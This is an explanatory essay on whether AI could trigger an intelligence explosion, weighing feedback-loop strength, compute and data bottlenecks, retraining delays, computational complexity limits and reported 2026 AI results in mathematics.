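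A loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration on its own can also be strengthened by others. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which make AI better still. In the fullest version of the model, the strengths of these loops add up. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 and a financial loop with a strength of 0.5 would each die out alone, but their combined strength would exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues leave the financial loops out of their calibration because they are slower. Their 15% threshold therefore applies to software alone, and the threshold for the AI industry as a whole is lower, though an acceleration that relied on money would be limited by the pace of fundraising and construction.

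### Why Naam sees a much larger gap

Naam also thinks the loop is too weak today to sustain itself, but he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply about 1.7 times. Both calculations concern roughly the same period, so the difference needs explaining.

The estimate of how much AI helps researchers could account for most of it. In another survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Replacing the fourfold gain with those values in the same formula gives 2% to 4% a point, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. A gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times would produce Naam's whole range. So people who accept the same model and the same r can still disagree by a factor of five about the strength of the loop because they trust different surveys.

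Naam has reason to prefer low numbers. He notes that OpenAI's models completed without help only 86% of the company's internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Judging by tests of coding ability, such models should manage tasks many times longer. If real research is so much harder for AI than the tests imply, a one-point gain on an index built from tests may make a model little more useful for research.

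Naam's disagreement with Forethought is different, because they are mostly estimating different things. Forethought asks what would happen once AI could do all the research. At that point, doubling software efficiency would by definition double the research workforce, and the surveys would no longer matter. The loop could be five times too weak today and still run away after full automation, provided r was above 1. Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but he argues that even fully autonomous researchers would face diminishing returns at every step, and he doubts the loop would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. In the model's terms, he thinks r is probably below 1 or soon would be.

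Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* gives a further reason, which challenges the assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much research. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents made the work go faster but helped much less with harder problems, and sometimes the gains stopped. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains. When Naam extrapolates the observed and assumed gains to a billion agents, they differ by orders of magnitude.

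Even a modest loss of this kind could turn the explosion into a slowdown. Suppose r is 1.2, but doubling the number of copies raises useful research by only 50%. Each doubling of efficiency needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the workforce can do only 1.5 times as much per month. Each doubling therefore takes 19% longer than the last, whereas it would take 11% less time if research doubled along with the number of copies.

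The estimates of r already include some of this loss, because they are based on the output of human researchers, who also duplicate one another's work. Naam's argument depends on AI copies being worse than people at dividing up research. That is plausible for current agents, which tend to have the same ideas, but less plausible for AGI, which would be at least as good as people at organising a research programme and whose copies could be trained to specialise. Naam acknowledges that the data are limited and that the returns could change.

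## Whether computers and data limit automated AI research

The model of the software loop leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. If better software let a laboratory run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, each researcher might just wait longer to run experiments. Careful planning would get more out of each experiment, but only up to a point, and later ideas would probably need more testing than earlier ones.

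Automated researchers also need chips to run, and training the next model takes chips too. Cunningham and colleagues treat these two uses as separate possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and data. Companies keep buying chips, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year. But data centres take more than a few months to build, so it is reasonable to assume a fixed stock of chips for an intelligence explosion that lasts months, though not for one that lasts several years.

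### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 at the start. The weight α sets how much each input matters at the start, and Davidson gives both a weight of ½. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other.

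If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. At ρ = −1, for instance, it is 1/L. Since K is still 1, adding researchers without more chips cannot raise the pace of progress above (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). This limit is 2^5 = 32 times the starting pace if ρ is −0.2, 4 times if ρ is −0.5 and twice if ρ is −1.

A more common measure of the same thing is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It measures how strongly companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without more of the other. Research speed then has a ceiling if compute stays fixed, which it does not have when σ is 1 or above. The table shows how much faster research becomes as labour grows and compute stays fixed.

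| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling on the speed-up somewhere between 2-fold and 100-fold. Critics of the software explosion cite an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about sixfold. At that ceiling, even unlimited researchers would barely achieve the sixfold speed-up in Patel's forecast.

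A ceiling also affects whether progress can keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is below 1, a software explosion is possible only if a fixed number of human researchers with a fixed stock of chips could also cause one. They find that fairly implausible, because ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved.

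Even at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling, the loop needs higher returns to research than before. With equal weights, r has to be above 2 instead of 1. The economist Parker Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at AI companies. They explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that r would then have to be above 3, which is higher than any of their central estimates.

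### Evidence from four AI companies

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data up to 2024 from four AI companies: Google DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (from 2023). This gave them 27 observations, one per company per year.

Over this period, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. How companies responded should show how well compute can replace researchers. Suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same. If σ is 2.58, a company uses about six times as much compute per researcher and spends three times as much on it. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much and spends about 30% less.

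The companies greatly increased their spending on compute relative to wages, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, at 2.58. At that value, the two would be good substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on research output.

Their other specification counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. If a company's compute and the compute needed to train its leading model both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. Models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The same increase in spending therefore has the opposite explanation, which is that companies paid more for experiments that had become more expensive, presumably because extra researchers could not replace them.

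This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. In the theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, which the second estimate depends on. They warn that the assumption could be badly wrong. It also fits poorly with research cited in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, according to which most research and development compute goes to internal research and producing data, not to final training runs.

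The first estimate also has problems. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just within the range for complements. With equal weights, though, the ceiling would still be more than 300 times the starting pace. The data also cover very few companies, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

The choice between the two specifications depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can reliably predict how a method will perform at full size from a test a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand times as many tests. A fixed advantage like this would not change the estimate of σ, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small tests could weaken the bottleneck.

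### Why the ceiling may be too low

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but an intelligence explosion could increase labour many thousandfold. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

The economic estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are right, researchers no better than today's best could already reach the ceiling that manufacturing data suggest.

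A large number of researchers could also get more out of the same chips. They could test ideas on smaller models, choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and rewrite code so that each run takes less computation. A washing-machine factory has few such ways to save on machinery. Davidson therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, based partly on conversations with AI researchers. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

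Another problem for the formula is that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as training runs, as Forethought notes. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the formula no longer implies a ceiling.

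This works only if experiments on models of a given ability remain useful. If researchers must experiment on near-frontier models, and the company uses every efficiency gain to train a more capable model, the number of useful experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. The world can therefore run fewer frontier-sized experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

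That is a good reason to doubt that the number of such experiments tightly limits progress. But many more people joined the field over the same period, and individual companies may have kept up the number of experiments they ran by buying more chips. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, gives evidence for the opposite view in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Josephson reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate, so a laboratory that relied on small experiments might miss the most valuable discoveries.

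Davidson also cites the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that bottlenecks seem weaker over long periods because companies have time to change how they produce. When workers suddenly become plentiful, a company has too few machines for them, but over the years it finds ways of producing that use more labour. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in days or weeks, though the speed is uncertain because finding a better way to do research may itself take experiments.

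If ρ is between −0.2 and 0, limited compute would slow research a little at first and a lot later. With a thousand times the labour, research speeds up by a factor of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0. With a million times the labour, the factors are 24 and 1,000. Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, where an explosion means effective training compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware. At Forethought's rate of one doubling every six months, that growth would normally take more than eight years.

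The formula also gives absurd results when applied to research with much less compute. The compute available for AI experiments has grown roughly 100 million times since 2012, and research labour perhaps a thousand times. If ρ is −0.4 and the weights are equal today, the formula implies that unlimited researchers in 2012 could have sped up research by only about 2.5%. Similarly, researchers who had only an abacus, and assumed equal weights and the same ρ, would conclude that all the chips in the world could make their research at most six times faster.

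A defender of the formula can answer the abacus example by pointing out that equal weights make sense only if more of either input would help about equally. That is plausible for AI companies today, because they pay heavily for both. In the abacus laboratory, a modern chip would be worth far more than another researcher. The result for 2012 is harder to defend, because AI laboratories at the time would surely have gained more than 2.5% from unlimited talented researchers. This is strong evidence against a low value of ρ when K stands for raw compute, but it matters little when K stands for the number of frontier-sized experiments, because that number has not grown in the same way.

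### Waiting for training runs

Even with plenty of chips, a laboratory would have to wait for training runs of about three months. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson concludes that the wait would delay acceleration but not end it.

On his median estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to an r of 1.25. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the laboratory must also halve its training time, and one more doubling of efficiency lets it train an equally capable model in half the time. The pace of the cycle therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

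The delay from training new models is much greater if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Davidson's simple simulations, software efficiency goes to infinity in about 5 months if improvements take effect immediately, about 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and about 16 months if it lasts 100 days. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under 10 months unless training runs have already become shorter or the lab can gain a lot without retraining, for example by giving existing models better tools.

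A minimum generation time would rule out literal infinities. Davidson's estimates also assume that a laboratory can shorten training by spreading it over enough chips. If some parts of training have to happen in sequence, retraining could slow an explosion much more than he estimates.

Research may also be hard to divide. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares it with ordinary production. A company that doubles all of a factory's inputs can at least double output by building an identical factory. But two identical research teams may make the same discovery, in which case the second copy adds almost nothing, so buying more chips would not remove every bottleneck. The constant-elasticity formula ignores this problem because it assumes that doubling both labour and compute doubles research.

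### Whether data would run short

AI may also lack the data to learn what researchers do. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that this would slow an intelligence explosion. AI research takes many skills that people learn from experience, such as designing experiments and coordinating dozens of projects, and much of what they learn is not written down. Some of the data doesn't exist yet because nobody has done the relevant studies.

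Reed imagines that every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wears a camera and explains their work aloud. He expects that AI companies would need months of these recordings to begin, that their first attempt to train on them would fail, and that many small delays would lengthen a takeoff by several years. This example applies better to an intelligence explosion that includes chip production than to one in software alone, where the experts and their computers are already inside the AI companies.

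Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. These are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, his company needs experts in such attacks, who are scarce. McIntyre warns that anyone who tries to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop". He has direct experience of how companies make training data now, but a shortage of experts, like other human bottlenecks, matters mainly before AGI arrives.

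In a reply to such arguments, Forethought separates three phases in which data could run short. The first lasts until AI matches people at AI research, and Forethought largely agrees with the sceptics about this phase. AI can learn from plenty of computer code, but much less material shows good research judgement. Companies might have to record researchers at work or build environments where AI can practise most parts of their job. Such a shortage could delay AGI considerably without making an intelligence explosion after AGI any less likely.

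Forethought doubts that the quantity of data would limit the next phase, the software explosion itself, because more efficient algorithms learn the same things from less data and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. It expects data quality to be a bigger problem. Companies now improve their data by filtering what people have written and by paying experts for examples, but both methods work less well once AI is better than the experts. AI would then have to produce better examples by thinking for longer, or practise on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

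If AI still needs far more examples than a person to learn something, it might also fall behind people at working with techniques it invents. Current models understand the transformer because they have learned from a vast number of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, there would be no such material. It could write explanations and practice problems for its successors, but this would take time and computing power.

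Forethought argues that these data problems would slow every step by about the same proportion, so they would not prevent acceleration. Suppose that AI would otherwise need four months to become somewhat superhuman and one more month to become superintelligent. If each step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks, which is still much faster. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

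The example works only if the slowdown is the same at each step. If the first step took 50% longer but the second took six times as long, both would last six months and there would be no acceleration. This could happen if answers became harder to check as AI moved further beyond what people know. Forethought argues that the slowdown would be constant because people's existing knowledge would be equally unavailable at every later step. This is plausible, but Forethought gives no measurements to support it.

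Past progress may also be a poor guide to this phase. Forethought acknowledges that better data may account for a large part of the measured gains in software efficiency, as Patel and Han's comparison also suggests. If companies made those gains by drawing on knowledge people already had, AI may not be able to match them later. Forethought also considers it possible that algorithms would improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, for example from 1.2 to 0.6. Forethought attributes this possible slowdown to a shortage of compute, not data, but accepts that it could very plausibly prevent a software explosion.

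In the last phase, AI would learn jobs across the wider economy. An excellent automated AI researcher might know little about how a particular hospital or factory works. Forethought expects that AI would by then have developed learning algorithms at least as efficient as a person's. Like Patel, it expects learning algorithms to be general, even though trained models often are not. For example, AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go with the same learning algorithm, though a model trained only on chess cannot play Go.

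If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. The main obstacle might be that companies refuse to share data that give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought guesses that AI would still learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Whether that happens depends heavily on decisions by managers, employees and regulators, which better learning algorithms would not determine.

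### How to test the compute bottleneck

Neither theory nor historical data has settled how much compute matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experimental compute could strongly complement research labour, but models only when AI labour can replace human labour. The effect of compute is hard to isolate in historical data because the companies with the most chips also tend to have the most researchers and the largest models.

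Ho and Whitfill propose randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small models keep working in large ones. If the researchers were AI agents, a company could also vary labour by giving some teams far more agents but the same chips for experiments.

The increase in labour would have to be very large. Ten times as much labour speeds up research 3.2 times if ρ is 0 and 2.3 times if ρ is −0.5, a difference that researchers could easily miss in noisy results. With a thousand times as much, the speed-ups are 32 and 3.8. The company would then have to test the resulting methods in a frontier-sized training run, which very few organisations can afford. If discoveries from teams with small compute budgets still worked at that scale, it would be hard to defend a low ceiling on the speed-up.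 If they kept failing, adding automated researchers without adding chips would probably achieve little. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments alone would settle the dispute, and current agents may also be worse than AGI at designing informative small experiments.

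## What computational complexity does and does not rule out

Complexity theorists study how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, it grows so quickly that a laboratory could not realistically buy enough chips to solve large instances.

Suppose a host has to make *n* yes-or-no decisions about a party, such as whether to play music and whether to serve fish, and wants a combination that pleases all the guests. There are 2^n combinations, so each extra decision doubles the number. The table shows how long it takes to try them all.

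| Decisions | At a billion combinations a second | On a computer a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 minutes | 0.001 seconds |
| 60 | 37 years | 19 minutes |
| 80 | 38 million years | 38 years |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 40 million years |

A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more decisions in the same time, because 2^20 is just over a million. If computers doubled in speed every year, the host could add one decision a year. Exponential progress in hardware therefore brings only linear progress on a problem like this.

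In most everyday computing, the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem. If it grows with the square of the size, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem 1,000 times larger. If it grows with the cube, the problem can be 100 times larger. The times in the table apply only if the host tries every combination, and there may be a faster method.

### P, NP and the halting problem

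P is the class of problems that some method can always solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Sorting a list of names and finding the shortest route between two towns are both in P.

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. Another example is planning a party where each guest names three wishes, such as music, no fish and dancing outdoors, and is satisfied if the host grants at least one. The host can check any plan by going down the guest list, but nobody knows a method for finding a plan that satisfies everyone that is fast for every possible guest list.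 Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT, where "SAT" is short for satisfiability and the 3 corresponds to the three wishes per guest.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also provide a fast method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. An AI system that could always solve either of them quickly could therefore quickly solve every problem in NP.

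Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, in other words, that P does not equal NP. This conjecture was still unproved in late November 2026, though Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote that month that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Even if the conjecture is false, the method might be too slow to be useful. A method that takes n^100 steps is polynomial, but it already needs 2^100 steps when n is 2, which would take the slower computer in the table 40 trillion years.

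Undecidable problems are harder still, because no program can solve every instance of them, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, working out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this. If a program could always predict this correctly, a programmer could write a second program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite, running forever if predicted to stop and stopping if predicted to run forever. The prediction would be wrong, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

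More intelligence would not make uncomputable problems solvable. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that an idealised ordinary computer, given enough time, could compute anything that any other machine can. As far as physicists know, a quantum computer could simulate any physical process, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps extremely slowly. A machine built on new principles might solve some problems much faster, but it could not solve the halting problem unless current physics is wrong.

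### The argument from complexity

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue against a runaway. He says that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. His main example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but solving the equations of quantum mechanics exactly is still impractical for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods, which are also the least accurate, take N² steps for a system of size N.

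He then supposes that designing intelligence is also an N² problem, so that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. A human team builds an AI system twice as intelligent as the whole team. That system can build one about 40% more intelligent than itself, which can build one 19% more intelligent than itself, and the gains keep shrinking. If the team's intelligence is 1, the systems reach 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, but none reaches 4.

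This ceiling depends on each system getting the same time and computing power as the last and starting its research from scratch. If research accumulates instead, an N² problem corresponds to an r of 0.5 in the model of the software loop. Each doubling would then take twice as long as the one before, so there would still be no runaway.

Naam would therefore be right if designing intelligence were an N² problem, but he takes the exponent from chemistry by analogy. Complexity theorists have not worked out how hard designing intelligence is. The best evidence is the estimates of r. Most are above 1, which corresponds to an exponent below 1, but they measure efficiency rather than intelligence.

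Walsh argues that computational complexity limits what AI could do. Even exponential improvement cannot keep up with problems when the computation they require grows faster than exponentially, and no improvement makes an undecidable problem decidable. He concedes that most of these results are about worst cases, and that much of AI consists of rules of thumb that work well in practice on problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he adds that there are limits to how good such rules can be, so a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problems well, even approximately.

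### Gwern's reply

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the fullest answer in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He breaks the argument into a series of claims: most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals; it gains only slightly more by doing so; and these slight gains never add up to much. He thinks every one of these claims is doubtful or false.

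He and *10 quick takes about AGI* both argue that people rarely need a method that always gives an exact answer, even in the worst case, which is the kind of method the theorems are about. Quicksort, a common sorting method, can take about n² steps on an unlucky list of n items, while another method, merge sort, never takes more than about n log n. Programmers often choose Quicksort anyway because it is usually faster. Sometimes people can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at recognising its surroundings can manage well if somebody sticks barcodes on the floor.

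Gwern also points out that two agents can face the same growth in the number of steps a problem requires and still differ enormously in speed, because theorists ignore how long each step takes. A powerful agent can also get more computers. More computing power helps a lot in chemistry, where a millionfold increase lets an N² method handle a system 1,000 times larger. It helps much less with exponential problems, where the same increase allows only 20 more yes-or-no decisions. To get much further with those, an AI system needs to find structure that makes an exhaustive search unnecessary.

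Small differences in ability can also have large effects. Gwern notes that a shipping company's profit margin is only a few percent, so planning routes 1% or 2% more efficiently would give it a major advantage over its rivals. He also compares animals' neuron counts. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron seems to have added less than the one before, but humans still went to the Moon and drove many other species to extinction.

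The shipping example is weak evidence about a technological singularity, because a laboratory that simulates a molecule 2% more accurately than its rivals may be no closer to a cure. The comparison between animals is more relevant, since human technology is much more than a slight improvement on what apes do. But neuron count is a crude measure, and no theorem relates it to what a species can achieve.

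### Hard problems with good practical solutions

Computers have solved travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities exactly, according to Gwern. For a map of 1,904,711 cities around the world, researchers had found a tour by 2007 that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, a difference of less than five kilometres on a 10,000-kilometre tour. Traffic delays a delivery company by far more than the extra driving would, so the problem's NP-hardness makes little practical difference to the company.

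Programs that solve satisfiability problems like the party are even more impressive. Engineers routinely use them to check software and prove theorems. In one case that Gwern cites, a program solved a satellite-scheduling problem with nearly 20 million yes-or-no variables in 14.5 seconds. The number of combinations has about six million digits, so the program can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. It succeeded because the problem had a lot of structure. A random list of wishes has much less, and with a little over four guests per decision, even a few hundred decisions can be extremely difficult.

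Naam listed protein folding among the problems that had resisted decades of work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. A simple model of folding treats the protein as a string of beads on a grid, some of which repel water. Theorists proved in the 1990s that finding the fold that brings the most water-repelling beads together is NP-hard. Yet in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them.

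AlphaFold's success is consistent with the theorem because predicting the shapes of natural proteins turned out to be much easier than folding an arbitrary chain. A protein that took centuries to fold would be useless to a cell, so evolution has kept chains that fold quickly and reliably, and these are very different from the worst cases in the model. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 shapes that researchers had already measured, and it compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives and for those that change shape as they work.

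Chess is hard in a stronger sense, because theorists have proved, not just conjectured, that any method for playing perfectly on boards of every size must take exponential time. The theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary board, whose size is fixed. Programs don't play perfectly there either, but they don't need to in order to beat the best humans. Gwern calculates from the ratings that a leading program of 2016 would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, at his peak. Ignoring draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

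### Where hardness persists

These successes support Gwern's reply, but they all involve problems that have structure to exploit or good approximate answers. For other problems, theorists have shown that even an approximate answer can be hard to find.

Suppose the host of the party tries to please as many guests as possible instead of all of them, a problem called MAX-3SAT. If the host makes every decision by tossing a coin, a guest is disappointed only when all three of their wishes are denied, which happens one time in eight. On average, then, seven eighths of the guests are content. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that if P does not equal NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction above seven eighths, even for guest lists where some plan would please everybody.

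So the best fast method a superintelligence could devise would have essentially the same worst-case guarantee as tossing coins. Walsh has this kind of limit in mind. But it is a limit on what a method can guarantee, and an ordinary program satisfied every condition in the satellite problem. The limits also vary widely between problems. For a travelling salesman on a flat map, theorists have found polynomial-time methods that guarantee a tour within 1% of the shortest, or within any other fixed percentage.

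Encryption is a more practical case because its designers try to make every instance hard. A common type of secret key is a string of 128 random bits. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to go through them all. If attackers got computers a million times faster, the designers could cancel the gain by adding 20 bits to the key.

This calculation assumes there is no shortcut, which nobody has proved. A proof that P does not equal NP would not be enough, because it would only show that some instances of some problems are hard, while a cipher has to be hard to break almost every time. Much of the encryption on the internet also relies on particular problems, such as factoring large numbers, that may be easier than NP-hard ones. A large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly.

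Basu and Sabin reported in late November 2026 that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption. But Aaronson, relying on several sources, was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back important results in cryptography. According to early December headlines collected on AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page, Anthropic's models had found theoretical flaws in some methods designed to resist quantum computers, and the US National Security Agency had warned technology companies about an unpublished discovery. These reports don't show that anyone can read ordinary encrypted messages, but it would be unwise to cite today's ciphers as something a superintelligence could never break.

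Attackers often don't need to break a cipher. Gwern lists ways the National Security Agency has got around good encryption, including stealing keys, tapping cables and tampering with computers in the post. A long random key would still protect a stolen hard drive if the cipher was sound and nobody could get the key.

The halting problem is the firmest limit, because it doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. It may still matter less than it seems, because programmers can easily tell that many programs will stop, and they can choose to write programs of that kind. Some researchers have argued from the halting problem that no general method could decide whether an intelligent machine will stay under control. Fox disagrees with their reasoning and finds that the impossibility does not follow for every trait people might want to check.

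### AI and open problems in mathematics

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that people who can work on computationally hard problems need never fear running out of work, because theorists had proved that some mathematical problems would always be challenging for computers. Gwern, who quotes him, replied that chess and Go are hard in much the same way. The results of 2026 are a more direct test of Myhrvold's argument.

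By late 2026, Epoch AI judged that the best AI systems could solve nearly all of Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. AI did much worse on unsolved questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, solving 2 of 68 in a run where Epoch fixed the budget, and 5 when all attempts are counted. One likely reason is that benchmark problems need known answers, so people can already solve all of them, whereas the Erdős problems were still unsolved after other mathematicians had tried them.

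AI has nevertheless solved much more famous problems with larger budgets. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it can. The Pioneer reported in *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) that the effort ran up to 10,000 AI agents at once for about 88 hours and cost millions of dollars in computing.

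OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. The proof covers the case where an outside force drives the fluid, which is enough for two of the four versions of the problem that the Clay Mathematics Institute set for its million-dollar prize.

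Many mathematicians care more about a fluid with no outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed in November to have proved, with the help of AI, that the flow can break down in that case too. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that they had not yet released a numerical calculation the proof depends on.

A Lean check establishes only that a proof is valid for the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that people still have to confirm that this statement is the real problem. In November, Alpöge also announced a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and specialists have confirmed that its statement matches the conjecture. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted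 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal proof is about 17 million lines long, and two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day. The problem had been open for 167 years, which illustrates how much easier it can be to check a solution than to find one.

These results are strong evidence that AI can solve some problems that people have failed to solve for a century or more. The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because mathematicians were already getting close and several expected it to be the next prize problem to be solved. OpenAI also had its agents work on P versus NP, but they did not solve it.

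None of this contradicts the theorems about worst cases. A program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stop only if it finds one. Before November, nobody could prove whether it would ever stop. If the proof is right, it never will, so Alpöge and Claude have in effect solved one instance of the halting problem. Turing proved that no single method solves every instance, and that remains true however many AI solves. Similarly, proving one theorem doesn't show whether some method could quickly find a short proof of every theorem that has one.

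### AI results about hardness itself

A few recent results do bear directly on conjectures in complexity theory. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its AI had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case must grow exponentially. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Anthropic independently announced its own disproof.

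OpenAI's method would not make 3-SAT easy. Its running time grows more slowly than exponentially but still faster than any polynomial, so P could still differ from NP. The company published a Lean version of the proof. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, this version establishes a slightly weaker result that is still strong enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 agreed to help lead an independent review, and *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported in early November that their verdict was still pending.

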